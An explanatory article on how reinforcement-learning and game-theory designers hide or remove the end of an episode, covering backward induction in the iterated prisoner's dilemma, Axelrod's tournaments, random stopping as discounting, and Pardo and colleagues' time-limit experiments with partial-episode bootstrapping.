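# Hiding or removing the end of an episode when training agents: unknown length, random stopping and infinite-horizon designs

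## Why agents behave differently when the end is in sight

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its environment's state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Most training is divided into episodes. An episode is one run of the environment from start to reset, such as a game of chess, a thousand steps of a simulated robot walking, or twenty rounds of bargaining between two programs.

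An agent that can tell when an episode will end may behave differently near the end. It has little future reward left to lose, and bad consequences that would come after the episode ends do not reduce its reward. A change in behaviour for this reason is called an endgame effect. Designers are most concerned about the case with two agents, in which one cooperates for as long as its partner can retaliate, then defects in the last round.

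An agent acting alone can also behave differently near the end. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as it could in a limited time, and included the time remaining in its input. The robot hopped along efficiently until shortly before the limit, then dived forward and fell, in what they called a "photo finish". A fall ended the run, so falling earlier would have lost the robot the distance it could still have covered. By the last moment there was no more distance to lose, and the dive carried it slightly further.

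Whether the dive is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. If the task is to cover the most ground in 300 steps, diving is the right answer. If the designer wanted a robot that can hop indefinitely, and chose 300 steps only because a simulation has to stop somewhere, the dive is an artefact of the stopping point. To avoid such artefacts, designers have tried concealing the length of the episode, ending it at random, and training as if it never ended. Judging whether any of these methods works requires distinguishing what the designer tells the agent, what the agent could work out anyway from repeated training, and what quantity the learning algorithm is designed to increase, because these differ more often than one might expect.

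### Horizon and discounting

The horizon is the number of steps or rounds over which reward counts. In a task without a limit, the usual target is the discounted sum of all future rewards,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ (the discount factor) is a weight below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps further off counts for about 37% of its face value. The discount keeps the infinite sum finite. In a task with a time limit the sum simply stops at the last step, and γ can then be 1, although Pardo and colleagues note that practitioners commonly keep it lower.

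A policy that maximizes a finite sum of rewards can do badly on an infinite one, as the diving robot shows. Discounting is easy to confuse with the continuation probability δ, which is the chance that another round follows the present one. Both make future rewards count for less today, but the discount factor γ is a setting in the learning algorithm, while δ is a property of the environment. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod combined the two into a single weight w for the next move, on the grounds that players value later payoffs less and may never meet again.

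### The prisoner's dilemma, played three times

Most of the evidence about endgame effects comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. In the version that Axelrod made standard, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (R, the reward) and 1 if both defect (P, the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). The general definition requires T > R > P > S. It also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout.

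In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator scores 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so both players defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* draws the general lesson that people who each act on rational self-interest can all end up worse off than people who do not.

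Repeating the game seems to give players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects in one round can expect punishment in the next. But when both players know the number of rounds, backward induction, which means solving a game from its last round to its first, removes that reason.

Round 3 is the last round, so it is a one-shot game and both players defect, whatever has happened before. In round 2 each player can foresee this. Round 3 will pay each player 1 point whatever they do in round 2, so each can add 1 to every outcome of round 2 and compare. Defection is still better. By the same reasoning, rounds 2 and 3 together will pay each player 2 points whatever happens in round 1, so defection is better there too. The table gives a player's total from the round in question to the end, assuming that both players defect in all later rounds.

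| Choices in the round | Round 3 | Round 2 | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The order of the rows never changes, so each player ends with 3 points instead of the 9 they would get by cooperating in every round. The same argument applies if the last round is round 200 instead of round 3.

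Backward induction in the repeated prisoner's dilemma assumes that both players know the length of the game, care only about their own points, reason all the way back from the last round, and expect each other to do the same. Real players may not meet these conditions, but the end can still affect how they play. For example, a player's partner might use TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move. Over three known rounds, always cooperating earns 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 points and always defecting earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The best reply is to cooperate twice and defect in the last round, which earns 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. This doesn't require backward induction, and a learning agent could find it by trial and error.

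Complete backward induction produces defection from the first round, with no change as the end approaches. An endgame effect, meaning a change near the end, appears when players (or learning algorithms) do only part of this reasoning.

Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, applied the induction argument to agents in training. They were commenting on a competition in which reinforcement learners play countries negotiating over climate policy in episodes of fixed length. They suggested drawing the lengths from a distribution instead, to remove the induction or at least "any weird behavior in the last period". They also trained two agents against each other in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with an infinite horizon, and the agents still converged quickly on defecting every time. Removing the end of the game therefore removes only one cause of defection.

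### The termination rules

A termination rule is the rule that decides when an episode ends, together with what the agent is told about it. A reinforcement learner is told through its observations, a human subject through the experimenter's instructions, and a language model through its prompt. The table lists the rules that researchers have compared.

| Termination rule | What the designer tells the agent | What the agent could infer | What training optimises |
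|---|---|---|---|
| Known fixed length | The number of rounds, and often the current round | Exactly how much remains | Reward up to the last round |
| Hidden fixed length | Nothing about the length | In a first episode, very little; after many, the length itself, if the agent can keep count | Reward up to the last round, as before |
| Random stopping, announced | The probability δ that another round follows | Nothing further, since the chance is the same after every round | Expected reward, with each later round weighted by the chance of reaching it |
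| Random length, unannounced | Nothing, or only that the length varies | From experience, which lengths occur and how often | Expected reward over the lengths that occur |
| Truncated segments of an endless task | Usually nothing, since the cut is not part of the task | Possibly where the cut falls | Reward over an endless future, if the algorithm treats the cut as an interruption |
| No episodes | That the task continues, if anything | No end exists to infer | Discounted reward, or average reward per step |

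Hiding a fixed episode length is the weakest way to conceal the end. Pardo and colleagues point out that when the time limit never varies, elapsed time is as good as remaining time, and an agent can measure elapsed time from the start of the episode. To do so, it needs memory or something in its observations that grows with time, such as a running score. An agent with neither cannot tell an early step from a late one, so to it the end seems able to come at any step. In both cases the algorithm still optimises reward up to the same last step, because hiding the length changes only the agent's input, not the objective.

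When an episode stops at random with an announced, constant probability, by contrast, an agent can't use the number of rounds played to predict how many remain. If the probability of continuing, δ, is 0.9, the expected number of further rounds is nine after round 1 and still nine after round 50. Backward induction has no last round to start from, and even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating if δ is high enough. If the length is random but unannounced, an agent may still be able to predict the end. For example, if a designer draws lengths evenly between 8 and 12, an experienced agent that reaches round 12 can be certain that it is the last.

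Truncated segments are used in reinforcement learning and have no real counterpart in games between people. The task has no end, but the designer cuts it into short runs so that the agent sees more varied situations. If the algorithm records a cut as a true end, the agent again faces a fixed episode length that is hidden from it. Pardo and colleagues describe this as a common mistake. Their remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, adds the estimated value of the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed the cut.

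### Axelrod's two tournaments

The practice of ending a repeated game at random became well known largely through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, in which entrants, mostly experts in game theory, submitted fourteen programs. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Every game lasted exactly 200 moves, and the entrants knew this length. TIT FOR TAT, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points a game.

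A known last move gives players a reason to defect on it, and some entrants did. Axelrod relaxed his definition of a "nice" program, one that never defects first, to include programs that held out until about move 199. But defecting at the end gained very little. Two programs that cooperate throughout earn 600 points each, while one that defects alone on move 200 earns 602 and leaves its partner with 597. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 over the whole tournament and the best of the others managed 401, so the first 198 moves affected scores far more than the last two. Axelrod judged that variations in endgame tactics explained little of the difference in scores. The induction argument implies that players who all follow it will defect from move 1, but the field as a whole did not do so.

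*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a second tournament, which drew 62 entries and used a new termination rule. The announced rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so δ was 0.99654 and the median game length was 200 moves. TIT FOR TAT won again. Axelrod concluded that the tournament had avoided endgame effects because no entrant could know which move would be the last.

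The rules described a random draw after each move, but Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair of programs: 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves. (His journal article omits the 156. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered it from the reported average of 151, and the notes to Axelrod's book give the same figure.) That average is little more than half the mean of about 289 moves implied by a stopping chance of 0.00346.

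None of this mattered for the entrants, who wrote their programs knowing only the announced probability and did not train them on the schedule. The surviving code, which Knight and colleagues got running again, passed each program the current turn number but not the length of the game. After enough games, a modern learning agent with the same inputs could learn the schedule, even though the announcement described random stopping. It could discover that no game stops at move 100, that one game in five stops at move 63, that half of those still running at move 156 stop there, and that any game that gets past 156 ends at exactly 308. It could then defect on move 308 without risking retaliation.

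The two tournaments are also weak evidence on whether the new rule changed anyone's behaviour, because Axelrod changed the field at the same time. The second field was four times as large, and its entrants included many computer hobbyists and had read a detailed analysis of the first round. TIT FOR TAT's repeated victory does not settle the question, because winning depended on which strategies it faced and partly on luck. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the original lengths, and TIT FOR TAT came first in about 63% of the runs. In the far larger field that Knight describes in *A new preprint* (2025), it did not win, and reinforcement learning had produced almost all of the top fifteen strategies.

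The explanation persisted despite these doubts. Axelrod (2000) still held that players have an incentive to build cooperation on reciprocity because they do not know when the game will end. This is reasonable for random stopping, but taken literally it also covers games with a hidden fixed length. Players in those games are just as ignorant at the outset, but they can learn which round is the last if they play often enough.

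## Game theory: what an unknown last round can and cannot change

Axelrod's explanation fits random stopping because a game with a constant probability of ending after each round is mathematically the same as an endless one. Other kinds of uncertainty about the length don't have this equivalence, and some give rational players no more reason to cooperate than a known last round does.

### Why random stopping works like discounting

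Under random stopping, round 1 takes place for certain, round 2 with probability δ, round 3 with probability δ², and so on. A player who simply adds up rewards, without discounting any of them, therefore expects a total of

r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …

where r₃, for example, is the reward that round 3 pays if the game gets that far. An endless game with discount factor δ has exactly the same sum as its return. Any strategy that is optimal in one game is therefore optimal in the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the choice between the two readings as making little mathematical difference. With δ = 0.9 and 3 points a round, both games are worth 30 points: the random one lasts ten rounds on average, and the discounted one comes to 3/(1 − 0.9). If the game stops at random and the learning algorithm also discounts, the two weights multiply. With δ and γ both at 0.9,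 each further round counts for 0.81 of the one before.

Random stopping is equivalent to discounting for expected total rewards, but not if the designer scores each episode by its average reward per round, which is tempting when lengths differ. Averaging gives a round in a short episode more weight than a round in a long one, and early rounds make up a larger share of short episodes. With a continuation probability of δ = 0.9, the rounds after the first should together have nine times the weight of the first. Under per-round averaging they have only about 2.9 times its weight, so defecting at once becomes more attractive than the announced δ suggests.

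### How likely another round has to be

The harshest answer to a defection is to defect in every round that follows. A strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then retaliates permanently is called a grim trigger. Two players who both use it cooperate throughout, and each expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects against a grim trigger gets T once. After that the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well, which pays P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

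R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The table compares the two totals at three continuation probabilities.

| δ | Expected number of rounds | Cooperate throughout | Defect now, then mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5 | 5.67 |
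| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each later round, so it gives no net gain once the player expects at least one more round. The expected number of remaining rounds never shrinks, so the comparison between defecting and cooperating is the same in every round.

No retaliation can sustain full cooperation at a lower δ than this, because a player can always get at least P per round by defecting. Milder retaliation needs a higher δ. Against TIT FOR TAT, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating to collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3 for these payoffs. At δ = 0.6, a grim trigger therefore deters defection but TIT FOR TAT does not. Axelrod's second tournament used δ = 0.99654, far above both thresholds.

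### Why an upper bound brings defection back

When a designer draws the length from 8 to 12 rounds with equal probability, players gain information about the ending well before round 12. The chance that the current round is the last rises from one in five in round 8 to one in four in round 9, and keeps rising until it reaches certainty in round 12.

| Round reached | Chance that it is the last, length uniform on 8 to 12 | Chance that it is the last, random stopping with δ = 0.9 |
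|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0 | 1/10 |
| 8 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 12 | 1 | 1/10 |

If both players know that no game lasts longer than 12 rounds, backward induction applies again. Players who reach round 12 know that it is the last and defect. In round 11 there is an even chance that another round follows, but both players would defect in it anyway, so cooperating now cannot secure cooperation later, and they defect in round 11 too. The same reasoning applies to round 10 and every earlier round. Four games in five end before round 12, but this makes no difference, because the induction depends on what the players would do if they reached that round, and both can work that out in round 1.

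Agents that learn by trial and error would reach this outcome more slowly, if at all. Against a partner that uses a grim trigger to the end, the best reply under this rule is to cooperate through round 10 and defect in round 12, with the two choices tied in round 11. If the partner adapts and defects in round 12 regardless, the best reply is then to defect from round 11, and each further adaptation moves the first defection one round earlier. How much earlier defection starts in practice depends on how closely the agents follow each other's changes.

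The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the upper-bound argument to the philosopher Gregory Kavka, and a more mathematical form of it to John Carroll. Carroll's *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987) used it to question how relevant cooperation in infinitely repeated games is to finite games of indefinite length. The argument seems to prove too much. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot deal with a customer more than 10¹² times, so by this reasoning the two should cheat each other from the first sale.

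According to the encyclopedia, the argument combines two incompatible assumptions, that the players know all the continuation probabilities and that they are sure only of some loose upper bound on the number of rounds, like 10¹². Under random stopping with a constant continuation probability δ, there is no upper bound, because the chance that the players are still trading in a thousand years is minute but above zero. If the chance of continuing instead falls to zero at some round, players who know all the probabilities also know exactly which round that is. This is a good reason to doubt that shopkeepers and customers ever satisfy the assumptions. It is less reassuring for artificial environments, where the designer writes the maximum length into the code and may well state it in the instructions.

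Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, used such a rule with people. Their games lasted between 7 and 17 rounds, the instructions stated both limits, and lengths of 11, 12 and 13 rounds had a chance of 4% each, against 11% for each of the others. The chance that the present round was the last therefore fell in the middle of the game before rising to certainty in round 17. Backward induction still implies defection in every round, because only the existence of the limit matters and not the route by which players approach it. (People did cooperate in these games, as they often do in games with a known end.)

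Removing the upper bound does not always prevent backward induction either. If the chance of another round falls and stays low enough, the possible benefit of future rounds eventually no longer outweighs the gain from defecting. The encyclopedia credits this observation to Becker and Cudd. Players who can compute when this happens can start the induction there, even though no round is certain to be the last.

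Whether cooperation is possible depends on how fast the probability of ending in a given round falls as the game goes on. *Repeated games with probabilistic horizon* (Arribas and Urbano, 2005) shows that if the ratio of each round's probability to the previous round's tends to zero, cooperation is impossible in games with a finite number of actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma. With random stopping, the ratio is always δ. It tends to zero with a Poisson distribution, a natural choice for a designer who wants random lengths clustered around an average. If the average is 10, the game is half as likely to end in round 20 as in round 19, and a tenth as likely to end in round 100 as in round 99. Although a Poisson length has no maximum, it rules out cooperation between fully rational players, as the 8-to-12 rule does.

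The result is less bleak when players choose from a continuous range, as firms do when they set prices. In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) studied games in which the chance of continuing falls towards zero. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition on how quickly that chance falls for there to be equilibria other than the one-shot outcome. Such equilibria can exist if it falls slowly enough. Unlike players who can only cooperate or defect, players in these games can cooperate a little less as the chance of continuing falls, which also reduces the temptation to cheat.

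All of these results assume that the players know the distribution of lengths. If the designer says nothing, the players' choices depend on their beliefs about the length, which the termination rule alone does not determine. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that δ is 0.5 or 0.9. At the start, the player puts the chance of another round at 0.7. After the game has continued five times, the higher value is about nineteen times as likely as the lower one, and the chance of another round is 0.88. A player who instead suspects that designers like round numbers may increasingly expect the game to end as round 10 approaches.

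The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) described prisoner's dilemmas between language models with a random length of 7 to 15 rounds and a known maximum. It compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. In fact, every game ran for 15 rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number but nothing about the length. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison because a player who knows nothing about the horizon and is optimistic that the game will continue can cooperate without any error of reasoning.

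### Caps and the spread of lengths

A game with a constant continuation probability δ has no maximum length, which is awkward for anyone paying for computing time or laboratory hours. Designers usually compromise by setting a cap high enough that few games reach it. The share of games that outlast n rounds is δⁿ, so with δ = 0.9 about 0.5% would last more than 50 rounds. The cap has to grow with the average length. With δ = 0.99, about 60% of games outlast 50 rounds, and reducing the share to 0.5% takes a cap of roughly 530.

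In strict theory, an announced cap of 50 rounds undoes the whole design because it gives players a commonly known upper bound. In practice, the incentive to defect in round 50 is tiny. Only about 0.57% of games reach that round, and a player who defects there against a cooperating partner gains 2 points, so at round 1 the plan to defect is worth about 0.01 points in a game worth about 30. A learning algorithm that trains on 10,000 episodes would see round 50 only about 57 times. From those few examples, it would need a precise enough estimate to discover that defecting in the last round pays. It would then have to make many more such discoveries, one round at a time, before cooperation unravelled back to the early rounds. A cap of 15 rounds would create a larger incentive, since about one game in five would reach it.

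A designer can weaken the remaining incentive by not announcing the cap or, with reinforcement learners, by applying partial-episode bootstrapping to the games that reach it.

The larger drawback of random stopping is that episode lengths vary widely. The mean is 1/(1 − δ) and the standard deviation is √δ/(1 − δ), so with δ = 0.9 the mean is 10 rounds and the standard deviation about 9.5. One episode in ten ends after a single round, about 27% end within three, and about 12% last more than 20. A pair of players that earns a steady 3 points a round will average 30 points per episode, with a standard deviation of more than 28. The designer therefore needs many more episodes to tell whether one policy is better than another, or has to compare policies on the same set of lengths.

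By comparison, lengths drawn evenly from 8 to 12 have the same mean and a standard deviation of only 1.4, but they let players tell when the end is near. Keeping the chance of stopping constant requires some spread. A designer can reduce the spread by guaranteeing a minimum number of rounds and starting the random draws only afterwards. Six certain rounds followed by a continuation probability of 0.8 also give a mean of 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Players then know that the game won't stop after any of the first five rounds, but this does not harm cooperation, because they can expect at least as many further rounds at that stage as they can later, and 0.8 is well above the threshold of 0.5.

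### What the folk theorem leaves open

A continuation probability above the threshold makes cooperation possible between selfish players, but it isn't the only reasonable outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. According to the folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than P a round on average can occur in an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is an equilibrium for any fraction between 0 and 1 in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of rounds.

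Two players could, for example, cooperate in every fourth round, defect in the other three, and punish any departure from this pattern by defecting forever. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they would average 1.5 points a round, half of what they would get by always cooperating. Yet neither could gain by deviating alone, as long as δ is above about 0.84.

Permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium at every δ. Against a partner who will defect whatever happens, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 in the present round and gains nothing later, however long the game lasts. Random stopping therefore removes the proof that rational players must defect, but does not prove that they must cooperate. The theory allows agents to keep defecting after a designer introduces random stopping, as the learners that Jiralerspong and Gidel trained did in an endless game.

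A higher δ reduces the trust that cooperation requires. Suppose a player is choosing between a grim trigger and permanent defection, and doesn't know which of the two the partner uses. With δ = 0.9, the grim trigger earns 30 against another grim trigger and 9 against a permanent defector, while permanent defection earns 14 and 10. The player risks 1 point for a chance of gaining 16, so the grim trigger is the better choice if the partner is at least about 6% likely to use it. With δ = 0.6, the possible gain and loss are both 1 point, so the player needs to be at least 50% sure. At the threshold of 0.5, the two strategies tie if the partner is certain to use the grim trigger, and defection is better otherwise. Designers who want cooperation should therefore set δ well above the threshold, even though cooperation is already an equilibrium just above it.

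### Cooperation before a known or nearly known end

A finite end does not always rule out cooperation between rational players, either, because backward induction works only if each is certain the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows this in a game with a known number of rounds and two players, Row and Column. Column thinks there is a small probability q that Row can play only TIT FOR TAT. Otherwise Row is an ordinary selfish player, and knows it.

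An ordinary Row who defects while Column is cooperating reveals that it isn't playing TIT FOR TAT, which would never do that. Both players then know that Row is selfish, so backward induction applies and they defect to the end. By defecting early, Row therefore loses all the cooperation that might have followed.

Column also has a reason to keep cooperating. Suppose the payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection gives each player 0, mutual cooperation gives each 1, defecting alone gives a, and cooperating alone gives b, which is negative. With n rounds left and cooperation intact, Column can cooperate until Row first defects and defect from then on. If Row is the TIT FOR TAT player, which has probability q, Column gets n. Otherwise, the worst Column can get is b, by cooperating once while Row defects. Column's average payoff is therefore at least qn + b. However small q is, this lower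 bound becomes large if enough rounds remain, and Row can share in the benefit by imitating TIT FOR TAT.

Kreps and colleagues proved that an ordinary Row will play exactly like TIT FOR TAT as long as more than

(2a − 4b + 2q)/q

rounds remain. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to a = 2 and b = −0.5, which makes the limit 6/q + 2. If Column thinks there is a 10% chance of meeting a TIT FOR TAT player, the limit is 62 rounds, so in a game of 200 rounds Row imitates TIT FOR TAT for at least the first 138. With a 1% chance the limit is 602 rounds, and the result promises nothing for a game of 200. The authors stress that their bounds are loose and that actual cooperation could last much longer. What matters most is that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a ceiling that does not depend on the length of the game. In a long enough game, defection takes up only a small share of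 the rounds.

This result is stronger than the folk theorem in one respect. With random stopping, permanent defection is always an equilibrium, whereas in a long enough game with a player who might be playing TIT FOR TAT, every equilibrium of the kind Kreps and colleagues consider includes substantial cooperation. The cooperation breaks down near the end, so fully rational players can produce an endgame effect even when they reason back correctly from the last round.

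The result depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who suspect that the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator. If only one player suspects this, both defect throughout. If both do, cooperation until shortly before the end is possible, but so is defection from the start. Cooperation can also arise when Column is certain that Row is not a TIT FOR TAT player, as long as Row is unsure whether Column has ruled this out. Row then keeps imitating TIT FOR TAT in the hope that Column is fooled, and Column cooperates because this gives Column a higher payoff.

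The right kind of doubt about the length can have a similar effect. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Backward induction relies on these levels of knowledge, and Bruttel and colleagues note that the number it needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It needs one level to settle the second-to-last round, another for the round before that, and so on back to the start.

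Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the length T can make cooperation possible. In his games, the players always know T to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, know that they know it, and so on for εT levels, which is ten levels in a game of about 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01. The chance that T differs much from its average is also exponentially small. Nearly any outcome that the folk theorem permits in an endless game can then be approximated in a finite one. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the margin was a single round.

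In Neyman's games, players can cooperate even though each knows the length almost perfectly. The length is not common knowledge, so they have no agreed last round from which to start the induction. Players under the 8-to-12 rule know far less about the length but still defect, because it is common knowledge that nobody will ever play a thirteenth round. Neyman's result, like the folk theorem, shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect that players will find the cooperative equilibrium.

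Neyman's constructions are rather artificial. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) gets a similar result from a simpler setup. Two partners repeatedly choose whether to work or shirk. Each knows privately when they will leave, and the partnership ends when either one leaves. If working lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 0.5. When the leaving dates are independent, each partner can cooperate until their own last round, provided the chance that both stay for another round is at least 0.5. The same condition applies when neither knows any dates. A partner with two rounds left still works, because the other probably expects to stay longer and will cooperate once more if given no reason to stop.

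Correlation between the dates weakens this logic. A player who is about to leave then suspects that the other is leaving too and so will shirk next time in any case. If the dates coincide with probability α and are otherwise independent, the simple strategy works only for α below 1/3 in this example. Salmi found a more complicated equilibrium in which players begin to defect at random as their own date approaches. It allows long cooperation for any α below 1 if the partnership is likely enough to last. Cooperation unravels fully only when the dates are certain to coincide. She suggests that organisations facing a breakup may do better to tell their members privately than to announce it, because members who are unsure what their colleagues have heard still have a reason to cooperate.

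## Single-agent experiments: time limits, hidden clocks and bootstrapping

Unlike fully rational players, who can work out what the end of a game implies before they start, a reinforcement learner has to discover it from rewards. Its behaviour near a time limit therefore depends on what it observes and on how its learning algorithm records the end. Single-agent experiments show these two influences most clearly, because no partner is adapting at the same time.

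### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues devised a very small task to show what a time limit does. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to state B and earn 1 point. It can't leave state B, and it loses 1 point on every further step there until the episode ends after T steps.

If k steps remain, including the jump, jumping earns 1 − (k − 1) = 2 − k points. The agent has a net loss of 8 points if it jumps with ten steps left, breaks even with two left, and gains 1 point on the last step. An agent that can see the time remaining learns to stay for T − 1 steps and then jump. Defecting against a grim trigger has the same structure.

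Suppose instead that the episode stops at random, with continuation probability δ. The expected number of penalties after a jump is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), so jumping is worth

1 − δ/(1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ).

This is positive only if δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.9 a jump loses 8 points on average, and at δ = 0.4 it gains a third of a point. The agent should jump at once if δ is below 0.5, because the episode might end before it gets another chance, and never jump if δ is above 0.5. The best action is the same at every step, so there is no endgame effect. The threshold matches the one for defection with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 because in both problems the immediate gain equals the loss in each later round. If the learning algorithm also discounts, γδ replaces δ.

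Now suppose that the length is fixed but hidden, and that the agent has no memory, so it has to treat every step in state A alike. If it always jumps, it jumps on the first step and ends with 2 − T points. If it always stays, it ends with 0. Pardo and colleagues conclude that staying is the best it can do. Episodes of exactly two steps are an exception, since jumping with probability one half on each step averages 0.25 points, but from three steps on, randomising doesn't help. Hiding the clock therefore prevents the last-step jump in this case. But the environment still gives a point for jumping on step T, and an agent that found a way to count to T could get it.

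### Why a hidden clock corrupts value estimates

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward that will follow it. They usually do this by bootstrapping, updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next instead of waiting for the episode to finish. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the earlier state towards r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is the estimated value of s′. If the episode ends at s′, it moves the estimate towards r alone, because no more reward follows.

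When the agent can't see the time limit, the same state sometimes gets one target and sometimes the other. Pardo and colleagues call this state aliasing, because situations that differ in a way that matters look identical to the agent. In a task that pays 1 point for every step a pole stays upright, with γ = 0.99, an upright pole is worth about 100 points with 1,000 steps left, 63 with 100 left, 9.6 with ten left and 1 on the last step. An agent without a clock has to assign one number to all of these situations. When Pardo and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps, the agent with a clock learned how the value declines, while the agent without one slowly settled on an average.

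A fixed limit looks like random stopping to such an agent, but the apparent probability of stopping in a given state depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, the episode ends on one in T of the steps it takes there, but if it always leaves immediately, the episode never ends there. These apparent probabilities change as the policy changes during training, so earlier experience becomes misleading.

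This is a particular problem for algorithms that use experience replay, which store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. Pardo and colleagues repeated a gridworld experiment by Zhang and Sutton in which storing more steps had made learning much worse. Once they corrected the treatment of the time limit, the agent learned faster and the number of stored steps made almost no difference.

### Two update targets for two different tasks

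The right correction depends on whether the time limit belongs to the task. If it does, the agent should see the time remaining, and the value estimate should depend on it. With k steps left before the current step, the target for time-aware learning is

- r, if the episode ends for any reason;
- r + γv(s′, k − 1), otherwise.

If the limit is only a convenience in training, the algorithm should estimate what would have happened without it. The target for partial-episode bootstrapping is

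- r, if the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls;
- r + γv(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit.

Pardo and colleagues compared the two on a small grid with two goals, one in the top right corner worth 50 points and one in the bottom left worth 20. Each move costs 1 point, and staying in place is free. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal.

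A standard agent has no clock, and the time limit is recorded as a true end. It correctly learns that a cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 49. In cells that are not next to a goal, it is equally likely to have one, two or three steps left, so the episode continues after its move two times out of three. Its value estimate for these cells therefore settles at −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × v(next cell). The table shows this estimate for cells at several distances from the 50-point goal, ignoring the other goal, alongside the values under the two corrections.

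| Moves to the 50-point goal | Standard agent | Time-aware, three steps left | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0 | 40.3 |

An agent four moves away can't reach the goal in three steps, so it should stay put and score 0. The standard agent estimates that it will score 12 and sets off, losing points on moves that don't get it to the goal. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping also sets off, but this is correct for the task it is learning, which has no time limit.

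The agents also differ next to the 20-point goal, where taking that goal is worth 19. If the larger goal is seven moves away, the bootstrapped agent values walking to it at 40.3, so it goes there. The time-aware agent takes the 20 points because it could not reach the larger goal in time. The standard agent also goes for whichever goal is closer, so it learns neither the best policy for three steps nor the best one for unlimited time.

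Algorithms that wait for the episode to end and use its actual total reward don't spread value to cells that are out of reach. But without a clock, they still can't solve the Last Moment problem.

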